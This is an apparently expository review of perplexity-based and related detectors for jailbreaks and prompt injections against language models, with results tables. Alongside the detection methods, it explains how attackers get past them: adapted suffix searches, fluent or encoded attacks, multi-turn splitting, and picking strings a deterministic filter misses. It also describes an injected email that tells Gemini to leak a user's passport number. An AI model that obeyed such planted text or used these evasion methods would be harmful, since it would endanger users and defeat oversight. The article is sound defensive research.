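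Nearly 90% of the machine-generated prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all except the starting strings were above 200. The human-written jailbreaks scored about as low as ordinary text. But some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the suffix attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases from the middle of a conversation, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, code, misspellings or unusual symbols.

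Some one-word messages, such as "Yes", "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity because GPT-2 predicts each token from the ones before it, and these messages were only one token long. A working filter needs a separate rule for them.

### Why prompt length helps

Short texts can score high even when they are well written. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 large to score 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Perplexity varied widely among texts under 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and was fairly stable among texts over 100 tokens. The model has little context for predicting the opening tokens, which make up much of the average in a short text. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77 and 188 when scored separately, but 61 when scored as one passage.

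Trivial details can also change the score. Many people leave off the final full stop when they type to a chatbot, and when Wang and colleagues deleted the last punctuation mark from each text, the average perplexity rose from 169 to 280.

Alon and Kamfonas therefore gave their detector the number of tokens as well as the perplexity. GCG prompts are fairly long because the suffix follows a complete request. A perplexity of 2,000 suggests a suffix in a prompt of that length, but probably not in a prompt of three tokens. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on the two numbers with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Each tree compares the two values with a series of thresholds, so the classifier can in effect apply a different perplexity limit at each length.

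### What the classifier caught

Alon and Kamfonas measured performance by F2, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks:

$$F_2=\frac{5\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{4\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false alarms. A missed attack therefore counts as much as four false alarms. The hypothetical detector described earlier, which caught 80 attacks, missed 20 and raised 50 false alarms, would have an F2 of 400/530, or about 75%.

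The best single limit for perplexity was almost exactly 1,000. The table compares it with a lower limit and the classifier on held-out test prompts. The published F2 scores imply that the classifier raised one false alarm, and they allow rough estimates of the other counts for the two limits.

| Rule | F2 | F2 without human-written attacks | Suffix attacks caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 |
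|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | Nearly all | About 250 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | About 335 | About 50 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | 1 |

The lower limit caught more suffixes but raised about five times as many false alarms. Adding length nearly eliminated the false alarms, and the classifier missed only 4 suffix attacks. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in this test, where they made up more than 1% of the prompts, so even 50 false alarms in 26,000 prompts could be too many.

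These results came from favourable conditions. The test suffixes came from the same tool, settings and pool of 67 requests as the training suffixes. GCG's default starting string also has a fixed size, so the classifier may partly have learned the length of a default GCG prompt, and it might catch fewer suffixes of other lengths. Only about 4% of the harmless prompts were messages that people had typed to a chatbot, and most of the rest were tidy items from datasets. Alon and Kamfonas acknowledge that data closer to real use would be better.

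The classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in the test set. Its recall over suffix and human-written attacks combined was still 93%, but only because suffix attacks outnumbered human-written ones by more than fifteen to one. With equal numbers, its recall would have been about 49%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) later confirmed this weakness on fluent jailbreaks, reporting a perplexity detector that raised no alarm in 3,000 trials.

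### Strange text with a low score

GCG begins its search with a placeholder suffix of 20 exclamation marks separated by spaces. Hardly anyone ends a request that way, yet the prompts that still had this suffix all had a perplexity below 18. After a few exclamation marks, another one is the most likely continuation, so each further mark adds very little surprisal and lowers the average. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they repeated the last token of each text 12 times, which lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 35.

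Alon and Kamfonas didn't count the placeholder prompts as attacks, because the exclamation marks had not overcome any refusals in their tests. This fits poorly with their rule of classifying prompts by purpose, since each one still contained a harmful request. The test set had ten of them, and counting them as attacks would have lowered the classifier's recall on machine-generated prompts from 98.9% to 96.2%. Missing these prompts matters little in practice if the placeholder doesn't work, but they show that text a person would find bizarre can have lower perplexity than most good prose.

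NVIDIA's toolkit includes a rule that flags long prompts with low perplexity. It divides an input's length by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79. An input of length 1,000 with a perplexity of 10 scores 100, so the rule flags it. A suffix attack of length 200 with a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.2 and passes. The rule makes some sense for human-written jailbreaks, many of which are long and fluent. On NVIDIA's data, it caught 31% of jailbreaks, with a false-positive rate of 7.4%. Many of the false positives resembled the instructions developers write to set up a chatbot.

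NVIDIA has a separate perplexity check for suffixes. The two rules flag opposite extremes, which is reasonable engineering but fits poorly with the idea that attacks are improbable text. Each rule works only to the extent that its designers already know what a particular kind of attack looks like.

### Counting word pairs

Neural scoring models have their own drawbacks. They give no reason for a score, and scores from different models aren't comparable. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural model with a table of counts. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* tokens, and they used bigrams, or pairs. The probability of a token depends only on the token just before it:

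$$p(w_n\mid w_{n-1})=\frac{C(w_{n-1},w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a token or pair occurs in the reference text. If one token occurs a million times and another follows it 200,000 times, the second has a probability of 1/5 after the first. A pair that never occurs would have a probability of zero and an infinite surprisal, so the researchers added one to the count of every pair. An unseen pair starting with the same token then has a probability of about one in a million, or a surprisal of about 20 bits.

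The counts came from about a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of training text. The researchers used its web pages, encyclopaedia text, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, program code and Stack Exchange questions. Anyone can look up which pair raised a prompt's score, how often it occurs and in which of these sources. The score also stays the same whichever model the attacker targets. If each model scored its own input, the filter would set a different limit for each one, and a model might appear harder to attack than another only because its limit was stricter.

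A bigram model considers only pairs of adjacent tokens, so it can miss nonsense made of common pairs. Boreiko and colleagues tried sequences of up to six tokens and found that the longer ones separated attacks from natural text less well. Most six-token sequences in a new piece of ordinary writing have never occurred before, even in a trillion tokens, so their absence from the table is only weak evidence of an attack.

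The researchers scored ten million eight-token stretches of natural text and set the limit at 38,276, the perplexity that 99.9% of the stretches stayed below. This is much higher than Alon and Kamfonas's limit of 1,000, partly because the scoring models differ. A prompt fails if any eight-token stretch exceeds the limit, so strictly speaking this is a windowed filter, not an average over the whole prompt. About 99.9% of prompts from a separate collection of instructions also passed.

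Most of the reference text was English, which affects how the filter treats other languages. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, but 29% of the German versions, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. It rejected none of the Korean or Chinese versions. The researchers describe the rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word structure, but that seems generous because the filter rejected more than a quarter of the German, French and Spanish requests.

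### What the limit costs attackers

Boreiko and colleagues then measured how much a limit on perplexity hampers an attacker who knows about it. They used 300 harmful requests, ten open chat models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and five attack methods. Two of the methods, GCG and the random-search method PRS, normally produce gibberish. The other three, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, are designed to keep the text fluent. A judge model classified each attack as a success or a failure, and it agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 2,000 responses.

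They first applied the filter to the unmodified attacks. Then they adapted each attack so that its search kept only candidates that passed the filter. The table gives average success rates across the ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
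| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter almost completely stopped the two gibberish attacks when they had not been designed to evade it. Once adapted, they regained most of their success, and PRS still succeeded far more often than the methods designed for fluency. PRS also places the request and suffix inside a ready-made frame of text, an advantage unrelated to gibberish that may explain some of its success.

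PAIR and BEAST lost almost nothing because most of their prompts were already under the limit. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports a similar result from a small test, in which BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 items. Perplexity also varied so much between items that any single limit would have produced many errors.

Adapting to the limit reduced attack success more on some models than on others. On Llama2-7b, success fell from 82% to 63% for PRS and from 36% to 24% for GCG. On the newer Llama3.1-8b, PRS fell only from 97% to 96%, so the limit did not necessarily protect newer models better. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Llama3.1's developers may have trained it to resist gibberish, because even the unadapted attacks that worked on it used fairly common pairs.

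The counts also show how adapting the attacks changed the suffixes. Against Llama2-7b, the original PRS suffixes made heavy use of pairs that never occur in the reference text. The adapted ones rarely used such pairs, and their mix of pairs was closer to that of ordinary prompts. The median bigram perplexity of the PRS suffixes fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the limit. The adapted GCG suffixes still used pairs that are rare but do occur in the reference text, and those that worked on Llama2-7b had an unusually large share of pairs typical of Reddit. For most of the other models examined, the successful suffixes from both methods relied on pairs from program code.

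The adapted suffixes were still unreadable. When Llama2-7b scored the PRS suffixes in eight-token stretches, their median perplexity fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, which is still extremely high. A limit that passes 99.9% of natural text must be loose enough to pass some very unusual text, and the search exploits this.

A stricter limit gives more protection. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that only 95% of natural text passed, PRS struggled to exceed 25% success on Llama2-7b. But blocking about one natural text in twenty would be a serious drawback for a chatbot with many harmless users. The researchers also took the most promising prompt for each of 50 requests, whether or not it had worked on Llama2-7b, and tried it on several larger models, including versions of GPT. Success stayed high on most of them, even with prompts made under strict limits. A strict limit would therefore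 probably protect other models less than it protected Llama2-7b.

Filtering also increases the computing time an attack needs. In a smaller test with 50 requests, the median PRS attack on Llama2-7b took about 3.4 × 10^16 arithmetic operations without a filter and 5.2 × 10^16 with the bigram limit. At 10^14 operations per second, a plausible speed for one data-centre processor, the time rises from about six minutes to nine. When Llama2-7b scored its own input, the attack needed 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or nearly 40 minutes, because every candidate had to go through the model. The success rate was 62% with either filter and 90% without one.

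Boreiko and colleagues argue that the slower attack gives a false sense of security, since anyone with enough computing power will get the same result. Forty minutes on one processor will not deter a determined attacker, although a developer might reasonably count the sevenfold increase in computation as some protection. Someone who copies a working string from the internet doesn't need to run the attack at all, and the researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out such ready-made jailbreaks.

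Earlier results had made fluent attacks look harder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes a version of GCG that searched for low perplexity and compliance together. The more weight the search gave to low perplexity, the less often the attack succeeded. The later success of PRS suggests that much of this difficulty came from GCG rather than from the perplexity limit itself.

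Even in the 2023 experiments, a modest weight on low perplexity got nearly all the attacks past a whole-prompt filter, though only 20% passed a windowed one. Boreiko and colleagues found the whole-prompt filter similarly weak when Llama2-7b scored its own input. They set the limit so that 99.9% of harmless prompts passed, and every attack prompt they had adapted to the windowed filter passed too.

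## Finding an odd passage inside a prompt

Perplexity is based on average surprisal per token, so a long stretch of ordinary text can hide a short strange one. Suppose a message has 200 ordinary tokens with an average surprisal of 4 bits, followed by 10 odd tokens that average 14 bits. The ordinary part has a perplexity of 2^4, or 16, and the odd part has a perplexity of 2^14, or about 16,000. The whole message has 800 + 140 = 940 bits over 210 tokens, or about 4.5 bits per token, so its perplexity is about 22, which is lower than that of plenty of good prose.

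This dilution explains much of how suffix attacks score under a whole-prompt filter. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, the perplexity of suffix attacks fell steadily as the prompts got longer. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a forum post that began as a course project, reproduces the pattern with a simulation that uses only the length and perplexity of the request and of the suffix. The simulated requests averaged about 15 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and the suffixes 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. Together, such a request and suffix have a perplexity of about 1,700, which is above Alon and Kamfonas's best single limit of 1,000. If the request grows to 100 tokens, the combined perplexity is only about 55.

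### Scoring the worst window

Windowed perplexity avoids the dilution. The filter cuts the prompt into short stretches of equal length, scores each one and keeps the highest score, so ordinary text elsewhere can't offset an odd passage. In the example above, a window that covers exactly the ten odd tokens scores about 16,000. A window that covers five of them and five ordinary tokens averages 9 bits and scores only 512. Overlapping windows make this kind of split less likely, but the filter has to compute more scores.

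Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring window makes false alarms more likely for harmless users who send long prompts. If each window of ordinary text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit, and the windows are independent, a prompt of 10 windows has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a prompt of 100 windows has nearly a 10% chance.

Neel Jain and colleagues tested the method in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used ten-token windows and had each of five chat models score its own input. They set the limit at the highest window perplexity in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. The windowed filter caught all the unmodified GCG suffixes, and the whole-prompt filter missed only 1% of them, on one model. Windows added little here because AdvBench requests are about a sentence long, so a 20-token suffix makes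 up much of the prompt.

The filters also flagged ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of prompts for testing chatbots. The windowed filter flagged 8.9% on average, compared with 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter. Rates ranged widely, from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16.2% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues called losing about one harmless query in ten untenable and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead of dropping them.

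Detection was weaker when suffixes were also optimized for fluency. In a comparison of suffix lengths, the windowed filter missed 17% of 20-token suffixes, 32% of 10-token ones and 27% of 5-token ones. A 10-token window worked best on average, but the best window length depended on the length of the suffix, which a developer can't know in advance.

Jain and colleagues concluded that such filters could be hard to evade, even for an attacker who knows about them. Boreiko and colleagues later evaded a windowed filter with adapted attacks. They point out that the 2023 attacks had low success rates even on models without safety training.

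Developers still use windows to detect attacks that aren't fluent text. *SCI-Defense* (2026) protects search systems in which a language model ranks the results. It scores ten-token windows with the smallest GPT-2, so that a long, natural description can't dilute the score of a short adversarial string. It uses other checks for manipulative text that reads normally.

### Marking runs of odd tokens

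A fixed window will always be the wrong length for some passages. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, instead label every token as ordinary or adversarial. An ordinary token gets its probability from a language model. An adversarial token gets the probability of a random draw from all printable tokens, a crude stand-in for the output of an automated search. The program then looks for the labels $c_1, \dots, c_n$ (0 for ordinary, 1 for adversarial) with the lowest total cost:

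$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{c_i}(t_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} |c_{i+1}-c_i| \;+\; \mu \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

The first sum is the text's surprisal under the chosen labels. The second adds a penalty $\lambda$ each time the label changes, and $\mu$ reflects how common the developer expects adversarial tokens to be.

Suppose each change of label carries a penalty of 20, and each odd token labelled adversarial offsets 3 of that penalty. The method then leaves a lone rare word unmarked. Ten odd tokens at the end of a prompt offset 30 and need only one change of label, so the method marks all ten. In the middle of a prompt, the same ten tokens need two changes, for a penalty of 40, so the method leaves them unmarked. With these invented numbers, the method finds an appended suffix more easily than a planted passage with ordinary text on both sides.

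Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests. With each of eight scoring models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama2 13B, it classified every prompt correctly and marked about 96% or more of the suffix tokens. The test was easy because the prompts without suffixes were short, clean sentences. The results show that the method can find where gibberish starts, but not whether it would flag a harmless message that contains a stack trace or a list of part numbers.

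### Surprising, given what the model expected

All of these methods score a list of part numbers as odd because the next digit is hard to predict. But the entropy is also high, as it is in a random password, so the surprise has little significance.

*Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* proposes a score based on this, which it calls "surprise-surprise". The score subtracts the entropy at a position from the surprisal of the token that arrived, and divides by the logarithm of the vocabulary size $|V|$:

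$$S_2 = \frac{s(t_n) - H_n}{\log_2 |V|}$$

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the divisor is about 15.6 bits. A token with a surprisal of 12 bits scores 0.06 if the entropy was 11 bits and 0.64 if it was 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal under the model's own predictions, so text sampled from the model would score zero on average.

On the same scale, where 1 is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, the post gives typical surprisals of about 0.4 for tokens in the requests and 0.9 for tokens in the suffixes. Entropy was about 0.6 in both, so it hardly distinguished them. The difference between surprisal and entropy separated requests from suffixes more clearly than surprisal alone.

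The post gives no false-positive rate, so the measurement is promising but untested as a detector. The subtraction should help with harmless strings that look random, but it won't help with an innocent misspelling in a predictable phrase, where the model confidently predicts the correct spelling.

### Counting characters per token

Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or an encoding that a capable model can decode but a safety filter can't. The disguise changes how the tokeniser splits the text, and measuring this change takes almost no compute. A common English word usually has its own token, but the tokeniser splits the ciphered version into short pieces.

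The filter in *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. Under GPT-4o's tokeniser, an English passage of 613 characters took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. A simple letter-substitution cipher kept the same number of characters but raised the token count to 294, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter flags text below 2.92 for this tokeniser, so it would flag only the ciphered version. The system has to tokenise every input anyway, so the check requires no extra model.

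They took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: the letter cipher, reversed text, digits in place of letters, binary, and Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9% across four tokenisers. They chose each limit on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, but this probably inflated the accuracy very little because they had only one number to adjust. Perplexity scores from three small models did not clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals.

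The near-perfect accuracy is for recognising encoded text. Some of the prompts came from a set of instructions about the video game Dota 2, and flagging an encoded version of one of these counted as a correct detection. The test therefore does not measure whether the sender of an encoded message means harm. The detector would probably also flag a programmer's message that contains a Base64 string and asks what it says.

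Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the basic measure mistakenly flags them as encoded text. Zychlinski and Kainan first check for such scripts with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. For partly encoded prompts, they slide a five-token window along the text, but they give only an example and no error rates.

### Adding up small shifts

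A fluent adversarial suffix may contain no encoded text and no window strange enough to flag. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) measure the model's entropy at each token of the user's message and look for a modest change that persists. They adapt a test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection, which can detect that a process has started to drift even when no single measurement looks alarming.

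The detector first estimates what is normal from the system prompt, a fixed set of instructions that developers usually put before the user's message. It calculates the median entropy at the system prompt's tokens, $\hat\mu_0$. To estimate the spread, $\hat\sigma_0$, it takes the median distance of the entropies from $\hat\mu_0$ and multiplies it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. A few extreme tokens have little effect on either estimate.

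Each entropy $H_t$ in the user's message becomes a distance from the baseline, measured in spreads, and the detector adds these distances to a running sum:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - \hat\mu_0}{\hat\sigma_0}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The sum never falls below zero, so a long stretch of ordinary text can't offset a later rise and hide an attack. The slack $k$ is subtracted at every token, and the main experiments set it to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$. It estimates that the suffix began at the token after the last one where the sum was zero.

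Suppose that the system prompt gives a median of 2 bits and a spread of 0.5 bits, and that the threshold is 5. A user's message might then produce this trace:

| Token | Entropy (bits) | Distance from baseline, $Z_t$ | Running sum, $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
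| 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.8 |

Tokens 2 and 7 have the same entropy, so a limit on single tokens would flag both or neither. The sum returns to zero within two tokens of the first peak, but the second peak is part of a run of high-entropy tokens, which triggers the alarm at token 9. The sum was last zero at token 4, so the estimated start of the suffix is token 5.

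Real thresholds are much higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's conference poster uses 43.9 to illustrate the detector on LLaMA-2-7B. The detector would need 38 tokens to reach that threshold if each token added the average rise of the last five tokens in the table. A passage of only ten tokens would have to average 4.4 spreads above the baseline. The method therefore suits long, mild suffixes better than short, extreme passages, which a window catches easily.

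### A test with perplexity held equal

Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 harmful requests with suffixes from five automated methods. GCG produced 200 of the suffixes, and the other four methods, most of which aim for fluent text, produced the rest. The researchers then chose 1,012 harmless prompts with the same distribution of perplexities as three of the fluent attacks. Half came from TyDiQA, a set of questions in many languages, and half from OpenOrca, a set of instructions.

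On LLaMA-2-7B, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The best windowed filter reached 0.77 and the new detector 0.88. The table gives the results for all six models, along with F1 scores. F1 is like the F2 score described earlier but weights missed attacks and false alarms equally. Flagging every prompt in this balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67, the same as the best score for whole-prompt perplexity.

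| Model | Best window, F1 | Best window, AUROC | Running sum, F1 | Running sum, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The gain is clear on the LLaMA models and Qwen2.5-14B. On the other models it is small or absent, and on Vicuna-7B the single most surprising token ranked prompts better than the running sum did. Results on Vicuna-13B varied so much between parts of the data that a 0.01 difference in AUROC is not meaningful.

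The detector was better than the windowed filters at locating the suffix. At the threshold with the best F1 on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that set off an alarm did so inside a suffix, and the rest were harmless prompts. For the windowed filters, the share that set off an alarm inside a suffix was between 17% and 46%, partly because a window often began in the request and ended in the suffix.

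The detector still raises too many false alarms to serve as a filter that blocks prompts outright. In a separate, smaller test with similar matching, it caught 84% of attacks and flagged 29% of harmless prompts. A 15-token window did worse, catching 82% of attacks and flagging 37% of harmless prompts.

The whole-prompt AUROC was 0.46, and it had to end up near 0.5 because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with the same perplexities as fluent attacks. This matching makes the experiment a fair test of whether token order carries information that the average loses. The result can't show how often a perplexity filter would fail on real traffic, where the perplexity distributions of harmless prompts and attacks may differ.

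### Is it the entropy or the adding up?

Alshaalan and Rodrigues describe the attacks as sustained shifts in the model's uncertainty. Their comparison on LLaMA-2-7B suggests that keeping a running sum across tokens matters more than using entropy. When they replaced entropy with surprisal in the running sum, the AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.87. When they used only the highest single-token value, the AUROC was 0.78 for surprisal and 0.71 for entropy.

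They kept entropy, arguing that the system prompt provides a baseline for it but not for surprisal. It isn't obvious why surprisal would lack one, since the model also assigns a surprisal to each token of the system prompt.

Other evidence also suggests that entropy may not reliably rise during an attack. In the forum post's measurements with GPT-2, entropy was about the same in the suffix as in the request. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy partway through a model's processing, using harmful requests without optimised suffixes. They too found that the trend across the prompt was more informative than the average, but on harmful prompts entropy tended to fall in Llama and Qwen models and rise in Gemma. Their setting differs enough that this doesn't contradict the results on suffixes, but a detector that adds up only increases in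 entropy would miss an attack that makes the model more certain.

### Does a longer prompt score higher?

A running sum can grow simply because a prompt is long. If a user's topic is slightly less predictable than the system prompt, so that entropy averages 0.2 spreads above the baseline, the sum would reach about 44 after 220 tokens. That is enough to trigger an alarm at the poster's threshold, although nothing in the text has changed. Even without drift, random ups and downs carry the sum higher in a longer text. If the distances were independent, with average 0 and standard deviation 1, the sum's typical peak would be about 12 after 100 tokens and nearly 40 after 1,000.

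Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the prompts on perplexity but not on length, and they report no test with length held constant. An attack prompt is a request plus a suffix, so it is longer than the request alone. But the harmless prompts came from other sources, including some long OpenOrca instructions, so differences in length could have helped or hurt the detector.

One of their additional experiments gives a reason to suspect that prompt length helped detection. They tried a slack of −0.5, which adds half a point to the sum at every token regardless of the text, so a prompt of 100 tokens can gain 50 points. F1 rose on all six models, with the largest gain on Vicuna-7B, from 0.77 to 0.85. The extra half-point may have made the detector more sensitive to weak suffixes. But because the sum then partly counts tokens, F1 would also rise if the attack prompts were longer than the harmless ones.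 Calculating the AUROC of prompt length alone would be an easy check.

### Unfamiliar suffixes and other positions

In the main test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned and tested the threshold on suffixes from the same five methods. In an appendix, they left out one method at a time, tuned the threshold on the others and tested it on the missing one, using pools of three, four and five methods. With the slack at zero, the running sum had average F1 scores of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.47, and the best windows had 0.51, 0.47 and 0.48. The running sum kept an advantage over the windows, of 0.02 to 0.03, only with the slack at −0.5.

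The scores are much lower than in the main test partly because each test set had only one kind of attack but many harmless prompts. A detector that caught 85% of 200 attacks and flagged 22% of 1,012 harmless prompts would have an F1 of only about 0.57. The comparison also favored the windowed filters, because it used whichever window length turned out best in each case. Still, a developer facing a new attack method has little reason to expect the running sum to beat a well-chosen window.

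Every attack in the study was a suffix added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test attacks at the beginning of a message or instructions planted in documents or web pages, which they leave for future work. Planted instructions may be harder to distinguish because harmless documents also change character midway, for instance when an article switches from prose to a table or code. A detector of persistent change would probably react to some of these changes too.

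### Deciding which prompts a guard model reads

A guard model is a separate model trained to judge whether an input or output is harmful by its content. It captures far more of a text's meaning than an entropy score does, but it adds computing time. Alshaalan and Rodrigues therefore tested their detector as a gate. LLaMA Guard read only the prompts whose running sum exceeded a threshold, and the system treated all others as harmless.

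They used a separate stream of 17,297 prompts, including 724 (4.2%) suffix attacks. They chose harmless prompts with about three times the perplexity of the fluent attacks. When run on every prompt, the first version of LLaMA Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt and had an F1 of 0.81. With the new gate, it could skip 42.2% of the prompts and had an F1 of 0.82. The best windowed filter avoided only 18.2% of the calls, and whole-prompt perplexity avoided almost none. With LLaMA Guard 2, the gate avoided 33.8% of the calls and F1 stayed at 0.73.

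The 42% figure is the largest saving at which F1, rounded to two decimals, still equals its best value. At the threshold with the highest unrounded F1, the gate saved 22.3% of calls with the first guard and 16.7% with the second. The larger saving also lowered the first guard's recall from 85% to 82%, or about 20 more missed attacks among the 724. F1 does not show this drop because precision rose when the gate kept the guard from wrongly flagging some harmless prompts.

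A false alarm at the gate only makes the guard check a prompt unnecessarily, so the detector's high false-positive rate matters less here than in a filter that blocks prompts. A missed attack matters more, because it never reaches the guard. All the attacks in this stream had optimised suffixes, the kind of text the gate was meant to detect. A harmful request in plain, predictable English might never raise the running sum, and the system would then pass it without sending it to the guard, the only component that could have interpreted its meaning.

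## Attacks written in ordinary language

An attack can consist entirely of ordinary text, with no improbable passages. The harmful aim can lie in what the text means, in a role the sender gives the model, or in the order of several innocent-looking messages. Such attacks also take little skill or computing power, since people write them by hand and post working examples on public forums.

Pratap and colleagues define attacks written in ordinary language, which they call semantic attacks, as fluent text that has a perplexity in the ordinary range and doesn't depend on any short stretch that a defender could delete. A perplexity filter therefore fails on these attacks by definition. Methods that look for an odd passage fail too, because there isn't one. Researchers still have to find out how many real attacks fit the definition, and whether anything else in the text reveals them.

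### Where the aim lies and what it disturbs

Automated search can produce fluent text if a language model proposes the candidates. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that prompts made this way had perplexities similar to those of harmless chat prompts. Some of these search programs append their text to an existing request, which can slightly shift the model's uncertainty. Alshaalan and Rodrigues's running sum detects this shift.

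In other attacks, the sender states the harmful request openly but puts it inside a story, a persona or an argument. A guard model can still recognise the words that name the harm, but a long frame reduces their effect on the perplexity score, just as ordinary text reduces the effect of an odd suffix. These prompts are most likely to stand out statistically by combining length with low perplexity. NVIDIA's rule for long, predictable prompts checks for this combination, but its recall was only 31%, as described earlier.

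In an implicit request, the sender uses a euphemism or a hypothetical question and relies on the model to infer the meaning. The words and their order are ordinary, so token statistics stay normal, and the request also lacks the vocabulary that a guard model might have recognised.

The sender can also split the aim over several turns, so that each message is harmless by itself. A filter that scores each message separately should then be no more likely to flag the attack than a harmless conversation of the same length. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (2026), the prompts in multi-turn attacks had perplexities between 17 and 80, and a perplexity filter with a limit of 175 blocked none of them. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), which covers multi-turn attacks on image generators, found that a limit of 1,000 missed over 80% of attack prompts, while a limit of 400 flagged harmless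 prompts about as often as attacks, or more often.

### Readable and unreadable injections against Gemini

Google DeepMind ran the same perplexity filter on both unreadable and readable attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains planted instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Three automated methods generated the instructions. Beam Search produces strings of unrelated tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) use language models to write readable text.

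The filter scored only the retrieved email, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute an odd passage's effect on the score. The researchers set the filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless emails and tested attacks on two versions of Gemini 1.5.

| Attack method | Planted text | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Unreadable | 75% | 68.75% |
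| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% |

With 20-token windows, the best size the researchers tried, the filter caught more of the unreadable strings, about 90%, at the same false-positive rate. It also caught 90% of strings that they had developed on Gemma 2, an open model, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro. The samples were probably small (68.75% is exactly 11 out of 16), so these differences may come down to a few strings, but the contrast with readable text is too large to explain that way.

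Shi and colleagues describe the filter as working extremely well on Beam Search, but in their later test on Gemini 2.0 it barely lowered the success rate of the best Beam Search attack. They took the best attack text that each method had found and measured how often it worked across many conversations, counting an attack as successful only if the filter missed it. The limit again allowed 1% false positives. The best Beam Search text succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the best one against an undefended model.

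The two results are compatible. A filter that scores only the planted text gives a string the same verdict in every conversation. If the filter catches three strings out of four, an attacker can discard those three and send the fourth to everybody. Recall over a collection of strings therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who can generate several and pick one that passes.

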